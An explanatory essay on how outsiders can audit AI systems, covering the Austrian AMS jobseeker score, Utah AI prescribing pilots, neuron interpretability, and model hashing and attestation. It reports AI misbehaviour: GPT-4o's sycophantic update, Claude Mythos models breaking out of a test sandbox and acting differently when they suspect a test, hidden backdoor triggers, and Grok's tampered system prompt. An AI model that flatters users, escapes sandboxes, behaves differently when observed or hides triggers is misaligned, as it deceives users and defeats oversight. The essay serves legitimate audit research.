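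Someone with access to the running system could have measured the penalties by submitting pairs of cases that differed only in sex. The documents explain the penalties and help to show what the developers left out. Austrian law allowed the AMS to collect data on how employers recruit and hire, but Allhutter and colleagues found that the model used none. Apart from the regional job market, everything in the score describes the job seeker, which makes unemployment look like a personal trait. A tester would notice that the system takes no data about employers, but would not learn from the system that the AMS could have collected it.

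The published equation helped more than access to the code would have. When the digital rights group epicenter.works asked for the scoring software's source code, the AMS (2019) began its reply by listing the open-source programs that Synthesis had used.

### Contradictions in the record

A system's makers write most of the record themselves, some of it only after critics ask. People without access to the system can check the record by comparing documents. Holl and colleagues explain that a cut-off can be chosen to balance correct forecasts for people who find work against correct forecasts for people who do not. The AMS later told the equal-treatment ombud that it had deliberately set the cut-offs so that errors would fall mostly in the middle group, where people kept full support. Testers would have found the same cut-offs, 66% and 25%, whichever account was true.

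The published accuracy figures are also less informative than they look. Forecasts were correct for 80% to 84% of the top group and 81% to 91% of the bottom group. So for every 100 people the model put in the bottom group, 9 to 19 found enough work to count as a success. Synthesis gave no figure for the middle group, covered only nine selected combinations of population and time, and did not report how many people with poor chances the model missed.

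The most contested matter was the role of the adviser who would see the score. Synthesis's first paper did not discuss it. After official inquiries, a second paper in 2019 described the score as a "second opinion", and the AMS stressed that advisers would make the decision. The AMS expected advisers to tell clients which group the system had suggested, and to give reasons when they overruled it. Allhutter and colleagues doubted that advisers would have time for this, since the system was meant to speed up their work. Advisers in Polish job centres, which used a similar system, hardly ever changed its classification.

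The adviser's role then decided a long legal dispute. The data protection authority stopped the project in August 2020, before its planned nationwide launch, partly because it considered the scoring a prohibited form of automated decision. In September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court sided with the AMS, finding that advisers had full authority to override the score, according to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025). Nobody knows how often Austrian advisers would have used that authority in practice, because the system never went into nationwide use.

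The last phase, evaluation in use, was planned but never carried out. The social affairs ministry (BMASGK) promised in a 2019 leaflet, *AMAS Arbeitsmarktchancen-Assistenzsystem*, that a recognised research institute would observe the system's introduction and report regularly. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that after the authority's order the AMS deleted everything it had developed, and that it will not revive the project. Johannes Kopf, the head of the AMS, said almost all of a €2.5 million investment was lost, and complained that public prejudgement of such projects undermines trust in institutions.

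The documents survived the system, and the economic research institute WIFO (2022) later reconstructed the profiling and applied it to people who were unemployed between 2014 and 2017. The documents also show who pressed for the system and what evidence its makers offered. They contain less about rejected alternatives and who approved the trial. On consultation, the equality and digital rights bodies appear in the record only after the AMS had announced its plans, when they were asking questions.

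### Documents for general-purpose models

Two standard formats make this kind of disclosure easier. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the *datasheet*, which describes a dataset in a fixed structure, including how many records it has, which groups they cover and what is missing. The *model card*, from Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, describes a trained model. Hauer and colleagues place datasheets in phase C and model cards in phase D, so neither format, used that way, would have covered the AMS's goal or its advisers' role.

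The eight phases that Hauer and colleagues drew up for scoring systems fit generative AI only loosely. The AMS knew what its score was for, but a chatbot's developer cannot list everything people will ask it. Training, testing and use also overlap, because developers keep changing a model that millions of people already use. OpenAI made five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, in about a year. For big new launches, the company publishes a *system card* describing its safety testing.

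On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began to withdraw it on 28 April. OpenAI explained the failure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which covers phases of the model's development that outsiders rarely see.

OpenAI trains its models partly by rewarding responses that score well on several signals, such as whether they are correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this change and others, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

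In the release checks that followed, the update did well on the standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, the tendency to please the user whatever the consequences, though staff had been discussing that risk for a while. OpenAI chose the good results over the testers' unease and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

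Users could notice the flattery themselves, but they could not have learned by questioning the chatbot that testers had raised doubts before the launch, or that the company had set those doubts aside because of the user trial.

In its account, OpenAI also explains that it could stop a launch based on tests of the harm a malicious user could do, but that it used tests for hallucination (making things up) and deception more to track progress. Someone who reads on a system card that a model rarely deceives people cannot tell from the score alone whether a worse result would have delayed the release.

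Readers have only OpenAI's word for all this, and the company does not name the people who made the decision. Still, the account is more believable because parts of it reflect badly on the company. OpenAI admitted that it had not announced the update, because it expected the change to be subtle, and that its release notes contained too little information. It promised to announce even subtle updates, to explain their known limitations, and to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour. Outsiders can check the first two promises by reading the announcements, but to check the third they would need to know about launches that OpenAI blocked.

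### Utah's staged release

A release decision is easier to judge if its conditions were published beforehand. Utah did this, at least in part, for a pilot that began on 5 October 2026. Nolla Health's app examines photographs of a patient's face, asks about their medical history and prescribes acne creams or gels. The state set aside its requirement for a licensed prescriber and limited the pilot to adults with mild to moderate acne and to a short list of medicines.

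Physicians review the app's prescriptions in stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician must approve each prescription before it goes out. For the next 400, the app sends prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them afterwards. After that, physicians check only a sample. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) describes a monthly check of at least 10% of prescriptions, while *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions*, from the local radio station KDXU, describes weekly samples. Finding out which is right would require reading the agreement itself.

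The evidence before release came from the company, Nolla. Its chief medical adviser mentioned more than 10,000 test cases, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. Nolla said its system had agreed with doctors in more than 96% of cases in internal tests, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State*. The pilot adds evidence that does not depend on those tests. Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* reports that Nolla must tell the state how often its app agrees with the reviewing physicians and report any harm to a patient within 24 hours.

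The early stages include few patients, though. If the app made a serious mistake in one out of every 200 prescriptions, and each patient received one prescription, there would be about a 61% chance that the first 100 patients included no such mistake. Over all 500 patients that chance falls to about 8%, so the reviews would probably catch one, but by then the app would already have been sending prescriptions without prior approval. The restriction to creams and gels makes this risk more acceptable than it would be for stronger drugs.

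A pilot by another company, Legion, has stricter published conditions. Legion's AI renews existing psychiatric prescriptions. A physician reviews the first 250 requests in advance and must agree with the AI on more than 98% of them, which allows at most four disagreements. Physicians review the next 1,000 afterwards, and the required rate rises to more than 99%, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. News reports of Nolla's stages give numbers of patients but no required agreement rate. The 96% from Nolla's internal tests is below Legion's thresholds, although renewing a prescription is easier than choosing a new one.

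If a company only has to reach a set number of patients, it will eventually qualify for the next stage, even if its reviewers often disagree with the AI, unless the state steps in. If it has to meet a minimum rate of agreement between its reviewers and the AI, anyone who can see the rates can tell whether it has qualified.

Utah's record also shows who had a say. The state's AI policy office explains in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that it cannot approve a pilot without the agency that regulates the industry. Earlier in 2026 the state let a company called Doctronic renew prescriptions by AI, and the medical licensing board protested that nobody had consulted it. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) replies to a letter signed by 11 of the board's 14 members. Utah kept that pilot but removed two drugs from its list. Nolla met the board before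 the state approved its pilot, and a physician chosen by the board oversees the prescription reviews. Testing both apps could show which one prescribes better, but not that the board was involved from the start only in Nolla's pilot.

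## What does looking inside the model add?

The physicians who review Nolla's acne prescriptions compare the app's choices with their own, which requires no access to the model. This should catch many mistakes but will miss some, and an inspector's chance of finding those depends on what the company hands over.

### Four kinds of access

Suppose the lender that scores people at 200 plus half their weekly income in pounds, and accepts scores of 600 or more, also takes 10 points off women's scores. An inspector who sees only acceptances and refusals might submit applications from a man and a woman who each earn £1,000. The lender would accept both, because the penalty changes the result only for incomes from £800 up to £820. The inspector can still find the penalty by searching for the lowest income the lender accepts for each sex, which takes about ten applications per sex if the range is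 £1,000 wide. An inspector who also sees the scores needs only one pair of applications.

For a language model, the counterpart to the score is the probability it computes for every possible next piece of text. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to some question once in 1,000 attempts, an inspector who asks it 100 times has about a 90% chance of seeing only safe answers. With the probabilities, the inspector can estimate the risk of a particular dangerous wording without waiting for it to appear, but only for wordings they think to check.

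A model's internal numbers are its *weights*, which are set during training, and its *activations*, which it computes anew for each input. An inspector who has both can follow a calculation, switch parts of it off to see what changes, or train a copy of the model further. An inspector with the training data can look there for the source of a fault, such as wrong labels or a group with few records, and check whether the test questions were among the training examples, in which case a high test score proves little.

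Some faults are almost impossible to find from outputs. For example, someone could train the lender's model to accept any applicant who asks for exactly £7,341 and has a birthday on 3 May. If people can borrow any whole number of pounds from £1,000 to £25,000, an inspector who submits 5,000 random applications has about one chance in 1,750 of triggering the rule. Seeing the scores would not help, because nothing looks unusual until both conditions hold. Researchers call a hidden rule like this a backdoor. Anyone could read it as an extra line in a formula, but a trained model would have it spread among the weights.

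Something similar happens by accident when developers try to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. They train it to "unlearn" the material and then check that it fails a test on the subject. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined public models trained to unlearn hacking knowledge. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and some did so through a mechanism resembling a backdoor. Test scores fall whether the knowledge is removed or hidden, but someone may find a way to recover hidden knowledge.

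Shone and Dunlap also compared the internals of models before and after extra training gave them hidden behaviours, and the differences helped an auditor find those behaviours. But the researchers knew there was something to find, so the experiment does not show how often an auditor would catch a fault that nobody had planted.

### Reading a network's neurons

A language model computes in layers, many of which contain neurons. Each neuron combines numbers from earlier in the network into a single number, called its activation. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these activations stand for and how they lead to the output.

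Researchers first hoped to match each neuron with one concept, but many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image model fired for both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores each concept as a combination of neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives a toy example with three neurons, in which neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean cat, 1 and 3 chair, and 2 and 3 bread.

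From 2023, researchers trained second models to translate combinations of neuron activity into separate concepts, but the results were disappointing. Teams studying the same model found different sets of concepts. A combination that seemed to mean "God" could also be active on text unrelated to religion, and lie detectors built from these concepts generally did no better than simpler ones.

In October 2026, Cammarata, who had helped to establish the view that networks are tangled, turned against it in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argues that most neurons are readable as they are, so researchers can study a network directly instead of untangling it first. The evidence from language models comes mainly from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, which anyone can download. Cammarata counts the positive and negative ends of a neuron's activation separately, as two "poles". About 90% of poles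 had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Jobs that look unrelated often grew out of one another during training. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", went on to "diy", and ended up detecting "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

A model's design also affects how easy it is to inspect. Cammarata retrained an old image model with later improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. The share of neurons in its last layer that were easy to interpret rose from almost zero to at least 99%. Developers may therefore be able to make a model easier to inspect without making it smaller, though this model was much simpler than a chatbot.

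The 90% figure is imprecise, as Cammarata acknowledges, because it depends on what counts as one job and on how many of a neuron's weaker responses the auditor considers. Cammarata's earlier project at OpenAI found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable in 2023, but the blogger thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything* that the two figures are not directly comparable. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata made a fairer comparison by going back to GPT-2 XL, the model from the 2023 project, and judged that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*.

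A stricter test of a neuron's description is whether it can be used to predict what the neuron does. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model. A second model, given only a description, could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage. That accuracy is less impressive than it sounds because the comparison was with random text, which is easier to rule out than near misses. The researchers also disabled neurons and replaced their strong activations with ones simulated from the descriptions, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage. Some neurons do mix concepts, such as one that mostly concerns Colorado but has a rare second role related to tornadoes.

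Others have looked at what a neuron adds to the output instead of what makes it fire. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron whose triggers look unrelated but which adds the name "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, although those neurons are generally related to the fact. An inspector who wants to know whether a lending model uses postcodes therefore can't expect to find a single postcode neuron and check whether it fires.

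Goodfire's business is interpretability, and Anthropic, which published Shone and Dunlap's work, relies on interpretability in assessing its own models. Both companies therefore benefit from favorable results. But anyone can download the language models used in this research, so outsiders can repeat the work.

### What Anthropic learns before a release

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, already uses such methods before it releases a model. Its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview has a section on the model's internals, which covers, among other things, large-scale monitoring of activations in transcripts from the model's training.

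The November 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.2 illustrates what looking inside the model adds. Anthropic tested the model in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to seal a model off from other systems. Most of the tasks were impossible without escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). But Mythos 5.2 and its sister model Fable 5.2 also voiced suspicion of being in a test more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

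The internal examination also looked for signs of test awareness that the model did not state. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how an investigator with interpretability tools examined transcripts from an automated audit, and a judge scored each one from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal readouts connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts reached that score, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

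Output tests alone could not have produced these figures. But cheema complains that the card gives almost no information about whether test awareness makes the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the model is more careful when it detects a test. If it is, the 3.1% understates how often it would break out in real use. If it behaves much the same either way, the 43% is less alarming.

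Internal examination cannot yet certify that a model is free of a particular fault, either. Nanda worries, Hindustan Times reports, that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does with no guarantee that they understand all of it. A neuron that is harmless by itself could be part of something harmful when it fires together with another. GPT-2 XL, a small model by today's standards, has 307,200 neurons and therefore about 47 billion pairs of them. If 2% of its neurons were unexplained, that would be about 6,000. Language models also have parts that determine which earlier words feed into the calculation for the next one, and a list of neuron descriptions doesn't explain what those parts do.

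Finding no faults in a model would not establish that the whole system is trustworthy. Knowles and Richards point out that a system can be unfair even when a component is faultless, and that people using a system with a biased component can keep it fair by correcting for the bias.

### Can people trust a method that nobody can read?

There is a serious argument that inspectors don't need to look inside the model. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek made it about computer simulations in *Grounds for Trust* (2018), and called their position computational reliabilism. Nobody can follow every step of a large computation, so if people had to do that before trusting the result, they would have to give up much of modern science. Durán and Formanek argue that a belief can be justified because it comes from a reliable method, one that mostly gives true results, even if the believer cannot say how the method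 works. People trust their eyesight on much the same basis.

The argument also needs a way to establish reliability without following the steps. Durán and Formanek propose checking that the program correctly implements its mathematical model and that its results match the world, testing whether the results hold up when the assumptions vary, reviewing past successes and failures, and consulting experts. If a method does well on these checks, people are justified in trusting it. Checking the program against its mathematical model fits machine learning worst, because a simulation implements equations that somebody wrote down, but there is no such specification for what a trained model ought to compute.

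The philosopher Alex John London made a similar case for medicine in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still do not fully understand how lithium works. Plausible theories about why a treatment should work have often turned out to be wrong. London therefore thought it a mistake to give up accuracy for explanations, and wanted to limit medical AI to tasks where tests had shown it to be reliable.

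A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening is a strong example for the reliabilist. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to the usual reading of their mammograms by two radiologists or to a reading supported by AI. The program marked suspicious areas and gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. With AI, radiologists found 80.5% of cancers at screening, against 73.8% without it, and they raised no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common with AI, though this difference could have been due to chance. Researchers could measure these results without knowing what the program's neurons do. The trial tested the program and the radiologists together, as hospitals would use them.

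The trial supports trust in that arrangement under those conditions. Suppose the program relied partly on a mark that one make of scanner leaves on its images. It would do well in every hospital that used the scanner and might fail after a hospital bought a different one. Someone who had found the flaw inside the model could warn the hospital in advance, whereas a hospital that monitored only results might have to wait a year or more for the missed cancers to appear. London's rule would reasonably require new tests after such a change, but a trial on this scale takes years, and hospitals replace equipment and software more often than that.

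A trial can also miss failures that are rare or limited to a small group. If a failure did not occur once among the 53,000 or so women in the AI group, the researchers could be 95% confident that it affects fewer than about 1 woman in 17,700. But if it did not occur among 200 women with an unusual condition, the same calculation would allow a failure rate in that subgroup as high as 1.5%. Looking inside the model might reveal such a failure but, given Nanda's doubts, could not rule one out, so these limits of trials are a weaker reason to look inside than they seem.

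The reliabilist also assumes that a system behaves in tests as it does in use. That is reasonable for mammography, since nothing about an X-ray marks it as part of a trial. It is much less safe for a model like Mythos 5.2, whose awareness of being tested appears to affect its behavior. More tests of the same kind would not solve this problem, but examining the model's internals can help in a way that testing cannot.

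Someone who wants to dispute a result may need more than evidence that the method is reliable over many cases, because a reliable method can still be wrong in theirs. A woman who doubts her result can ask another radiologist to look at the same images, without knowing anything about the program. CK had no comparable second opinion on whether she would pay her phone bill, so she needed the reasons for her score to contest it.

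A system can also be reliable at the wrong thing. Wood gives the example of a weapon that dependably finds and hits enemy vehicles but ignores nearby civilians. A weapon that hits its targets less dependably could be more ethical if the reason is that it holds fire when civilians are near. Similarly, a lender's model might predict repayment very accurately by using postcodes, but we couldn't tell from its accuracy whether the lender ought to use them.

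### Does the public need to know how a system works?

Knowles and Richards expect public explanations of a system's workings to erode trust. They are stricter than London about what experts must be able to understand. If nobody can explain to the relevant experts how a system reaches its decisions, they would keep it out of decision-making. Taken literally, that might exclude the mammography program. They also want members of the public to be able to challenge AI systems, and see lawsuits as a way to build up the precedents that regulators need. But in their view a challenger needs to know who decided that the system was good enough, and why, and an account of the computation does not include that.

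Their prediction about trust needs experimental testing, and they report no experiments. It also seems too general. A bank can publish an explanation for customers who want one without suggesting that everyone has to study it. And if an explanation lowers trust by revealing a penalty for living in certain postcodes, hiding the explanation would only preserve trust that the lender had not earned.

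The democratic case for a right to explanation is more about power than trust. Pamuk's *Beyond Transparency* begins with "Catch and Revoke", a policy the US State Department announced in March 2025. The department used an AI tool to search foreign students' social media accounts for support of designated terrorist groups, and revoked the visas of those it identified. News outlets reported 1,400 revocations in the first month and a half. The government did not show the students the evidence or explain how it was using the tool, so the public could not understand the policy in detail or hold anyone accountable for it.

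Pamuk doubts that the usual kinds of explanation would fix this. One kind tells people what would have to change for them to get a different result, much as the Court of Justice suggested for CK. This helps them get what they want, but they have to take the advice on authority. Pamuk imagines a child protection system that tells parents to get mental health treatment or move house if they want to keep their child. The parents would have little choice but to obey, even if the advice made no sense to them, so the explanation would give the state more power over them. Their obedience would also make the system's predictions more accurate, and so make the system harder to reform.

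Publishing the technical details has a different drawback. Most people need an expert to interpret them, and the experts often work for the companies that build the systems, so they can choose what to emphasise or leave out. Many technical explanations also come from a simpler model that may imitate the complex one poorly. The 43% figure for Mythos 5.2 similarly reached the public through the investigator's tools, a judge's scores and Anthropic's choice of what to print, and readers outside the company cannot check any of these.

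Pamuk wants officials to justify the system as a whole by explaining why they set it up, why it pursues the goal it does, and who gains and who loses from it. Citizens could then judge the answers by standards they have settled through politics. For the Austrian AMS, officials would have had to defend the decision to spend less on the people with the worst chances of finding work. But the outcry over the published equation suggests that seeing a system's workings can also be useful to the public. Still, people could not tell from the equation how often losing points would deprive a woman of help. For that, they would have needed the kind of account Pamuk wants.

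Pamuk agrees with Knowles and Richards that most people don't need a description of the computation, but they disagree about what to leave to experts. Knowles and Richards would have auditors decide whether a system is fair. Pamuk replies that auditors have to choose what fairness means before they can measure it, and that their technical skill gives them no special right to make that choice for everyone else.

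## How can anyone tell that the system in use is the one that was inspected?

An auditor's finding applies to the system the auditor examined, and the public may be using a different one. A lender might pass an audit in March and retrain its model on newer loans in April, or keep the model and raise the score applicants need. A chatbot's operator can also rewrite the model's instructions, add or remove filters, or send some requests to another model. Users may not be able to see any of these changes, and OpenAI did not announce the update that made GPT-4o flattering. If people trust a system because it passed an audit, their trust is warranted only while the audit still describes the system.

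### One model, two products

In June 2026 Anthropic released a single trained model as two products. Claude Mythos 5 went to vetted organisations that defend critical software, and Claude Fable 5 went to everyone. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the two have the same weights, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards called classifiers. These separate AI systems look for requests about hacking, biology or chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one. When a classifier flags a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. At launch Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions and promised to tell users each time.

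The two products therefore get very different results on the same test. Mythos 5 scored far higher than Opus 4.8 on hacking tasks, while Fable 5 did about as well as Opus 4.8 because its classifiers kept passing the work to that model. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 for some purposes and Fable 5 for others, and labelled the results to show which one was tested. A reader who overlooks the label could attribute the wrong score to the public product.

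One safeguard in Fable 5 was harder to detect. Willison (2026) quoted the original system card, in which Anthropic said it would limit the model's help with building advanced AI models in ways "not visible to the user". Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would make the answers less useful, for example by altering the request or adjusting the model's activations. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. At that rate, an inspector who sent 1,000 typical requests would have had about a 74% chance of never triggering the safeguard, and one who did trigger it would have seen only a less useful answer.

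People learned of the safeguard because Anthropic had described it in a 319-page document. Researchers objected, and within days Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). Flagged requests would now go to Opus 4.8, with a notice to the user.

The arrangement has kept changing. By the autumn, Opus 5 was answering flagged requests about biology and chemistry, while Opus 4.8 still answered those about hacking, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. Anthropic updated the biology classifier on 6 August for its own apps and developer platform, but customers using the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait. Businesses that use the developer interface get a refusal instead of an answer from another model unless they set up a fallback themselves.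 The classifiers also read files, search results and stored memories, so the same question can go to different models in two conversations. An inspector's report on "Fable 5" would need to give the date and the access route, and say how many answers came from another model.

### Which route did the inspector use?

A dispute over voting information shows why it matters how testers access a chatbot. In October 2026, before the US midterm elections, a consultancy tested seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG). NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate. Errors in 5.9% of answers could have led a voter to miss a deadline, for example. Claude was wrong one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. In an example that NPR saw,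 Claude told a Michigan voter that registration deadlines were later than they really were.

Anthropic replied that IFPG had done part of its research through the developer interface, where some of Claude's key safeguards may not have been active. IFPG said that in a separate internal study it had compared Claude's answers through that interface with those on the website and found them similar.

Both statements could be true if the missing safeguards make little difference to answers about voting dates. Anthropic said only that safeguards "may" have been off, and NPR's report does not say how many questions IFPG compared or how close the results had to be to count as comparable. Anthropic could help settle the matter by listing which safeguards run on each route, and IFPG by publishing its comparison. Even if Anthropic is right, the result matters to people who use other companies' products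 built on the developer interface.

Meta made a similar objection in 2024, after testers found that its Llama 2 model told Californians they could vote by text message. Meta said Llama 2 was for developers, and when it put the same questions to its public product, Meta AI, most answers directed people to official sources, according to CBS News' *AI chatbots are serving up wildly inaccurate election information, new study says*. Developer interfaces let inspectors automate thousands of questions, but companies can make this objection whenever inspectors use them. The best protection is to ask the public product a sample of the questions too, as IFPG did.

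### What publishing Grok's instructions allowed people to check

On 14 May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began to bring up alleged violence against white people in South Africa when users of X asked about other things. According to xAI's statement in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives along with each question. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. A system prompt can be changed without altering the model's weights, so inspecting the weights would not have caught the problem.

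xAI promised to publish its system prompts from then on, so that the public could comment on every change. Outsiders could now read the instructions, compare one version with the next, and look for a likely cause if Grok's behaviour changed. This became useful when xAI reversed prompt changes after racist responses from Grok, as The Decoder reported (2025).

But readers of a published prompt still have to take xAI's word that Grok uses it. Whoever made the change in May bypassed xAI's review process, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. The same person could presumably have changed the live prompt without updating the public copy. Engadget also reports that xAI promised further checks on employees' changes and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock, but outsiders cannot confirm from the prompts that either exists.

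The prompts also don't explain the original failure. heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* points out that xAI did not say how an unauthorised person got such access or why nobody at the company noticed at first. Around the same time, Grok questioned the Holocaust death toll, and The Decoder reported that xAI had not said whether the same change was responsible. A dated record of every prompt Grok had used could have helped to answer that.

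### Fingerprints and public logs

Engineers can identify a version of a model exactly with a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from the model's file. Changing a single number in the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash. If an auditor records the hash of the model she tested, anyone who later has a model file can compute its hash and check whether the two match. A developer can also sign the hash with a secret key, which shows who vouched for the file. *Sentry* (2025) describes how Sigstore, a widely used signing framework, also records signatures in a public log.

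Computing a hash takes time because the program has to read the whole file, and the largest models exceed a terabyte. Developers also have to repeat the work after every change to the model, as *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) explains. The paper proposes computing the hash on graphics chips, where the model already runs, because ordinary processors are too slow for checks at every stage.

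Many people also run a compressed copy of a model instead of the file the developer signed. The copy, usually made by someone else, stores each number less precisely so that the model fits on a personal computer. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most downloaded collections of such copies. To prove that a copy came from the signed original, someone would have to compress the original in the same way and get an identical file. None of the 198 came with enough information to do this, mainly because nobody had recorded the software settings used to compress the model. By comparison, people can rebuild more than 96% of the packages in Debian, an open-source operating system, and get identical files.

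The problem looks fixable. In a trial with four collections, Liu and Tsai recreated seven of eight files exactly on one common type of processor after supplying two missing settings. They also found a setting that produced identical files on every platform they tested, with almost no loss of quality.

Correcting a typo changes a hash just as replacing the model does, so inspectors have to decide in advance which changes require a new test. They also have to decide whether to hash the instructions and filters as well as the model. A match with the model's hash doesn't show that the model is good. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) makes this point and adds that there is no generally effective method for finding backdoors, even with full access to the weights.

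A public log helps with a different problem: a company could change its records after something goes wrong. *Atlas* (2025) proposes a system for recording how developers build models, using a log that people can add to but cannot remove entries from unnoticed. The log hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one hash remains. If anyone alters an old entry, the final hash changes, and anyone who saved a copy of the earlier hash can detect it. Developers' software submits signed records of the data, settings and weights, and users can leave the checking to a specialist service. If xAI had logged Grok's prompts this way, nobody could have changed the records from May 2025 unnoticed. But the log would not correct a false entry, and a log of approved versions does not show which one is answering questions now.

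### Hardware that reports what it is running

Users of an online service don't have the model file, so someone else has to compute its hash, and the operator has an interest in the result. One solution is to have the processor compute it. Some modern chips can run a program in a sealed area of memory that even the computer's owner cannot read or alter. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes how a person can check such a program remotely. The person sends a random number, and the chip returns a signed report containing that number and a hash of the program and settings it loaded. The signing key can be traced to the chip's manufacturer, and the random number stops the operator from sending an old report. This process, called remote attestation, lets a company prove which model it is running while keeping the model secret.

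*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses a sealed area of the hardware to tie an audit to the system in use. The developer and the auditor load the model and the test into this area, and neither sees the other's material. The hardware then signs a statement containing the result and the hashes of the model and the test, and publishes it to a public log. When someone later uses the service, the hardware checks that the model has the same hash and stops if it doesn't. Each answer comes with evidence that the audited model produced it.

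Their prototype was expensive to run. A small model, Llama-3.1-8B, cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (pieces of text about the length of a short word) on ordinary processors, compared with $2.61 without the sealed area and $0.12 on a graphics chip. Newer graphics chips have their own sealed areas, which add much less overhead. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran a similar model on one of these chips and found that the sealed area reduced its output rate by less than 3% when it served 64 requests at once, and by about 15% with a single request. The largest models need many chips, however, and Schnabl and colleagues noted that the technology did not yet support this.

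Users also have to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the operator, and researchers have found ways to attack sealed areas. The check covers only what the designers chose to include. If they hash the model but not the system prompt, a change like the one to Grok would not cause a mismatch. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) extends attestation to the filters around an AI agent. This can show that a filter ran, but a badly designed filter can still let harmful requests through. The biggest obstacle for inspectors is that the operator has to install the hardware and agree to issue the reports.

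### Testing a service from outside

Without that cooperation, an inspector can only send questions and check whether the answers look like the right model's. Suppose the inspected model answers 90% of a set of questions correctly, and the inspector suspects that the operator has replaced it with one that gets 80% right. She asks 100 questions. The inspected model would score 90 on average, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.9 × 0.1) = 3, and about 95% of its scores would be above 90 − 1.645 × 3, or roughly 85. If she accuses the operator whenever the score is lower than that, she will wrongly accuse an honest one about 5% of the time. The substitute would score 80 on average, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 4. The cut-off is about 1.27 standard deviations above that average, so she would catch the substitute about 90% of the time.

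The general formula for the number of questions is

n = [(1.645 × √(p(1 − p)) + 1.282 × √(q(1 − q))) ÷ (p − q)]²

where p is the accuracy of the inspected model and q that of the substitute. With 0.9 and 0.8 it gives 101. If the substitute gets 88% right, so that the gap is only 2 points, the answer is about 2,070. The gap is five times smaller, and the number of questions grows with the square of that, with a small reduction because scores near 88% vary less than scores near 80%.

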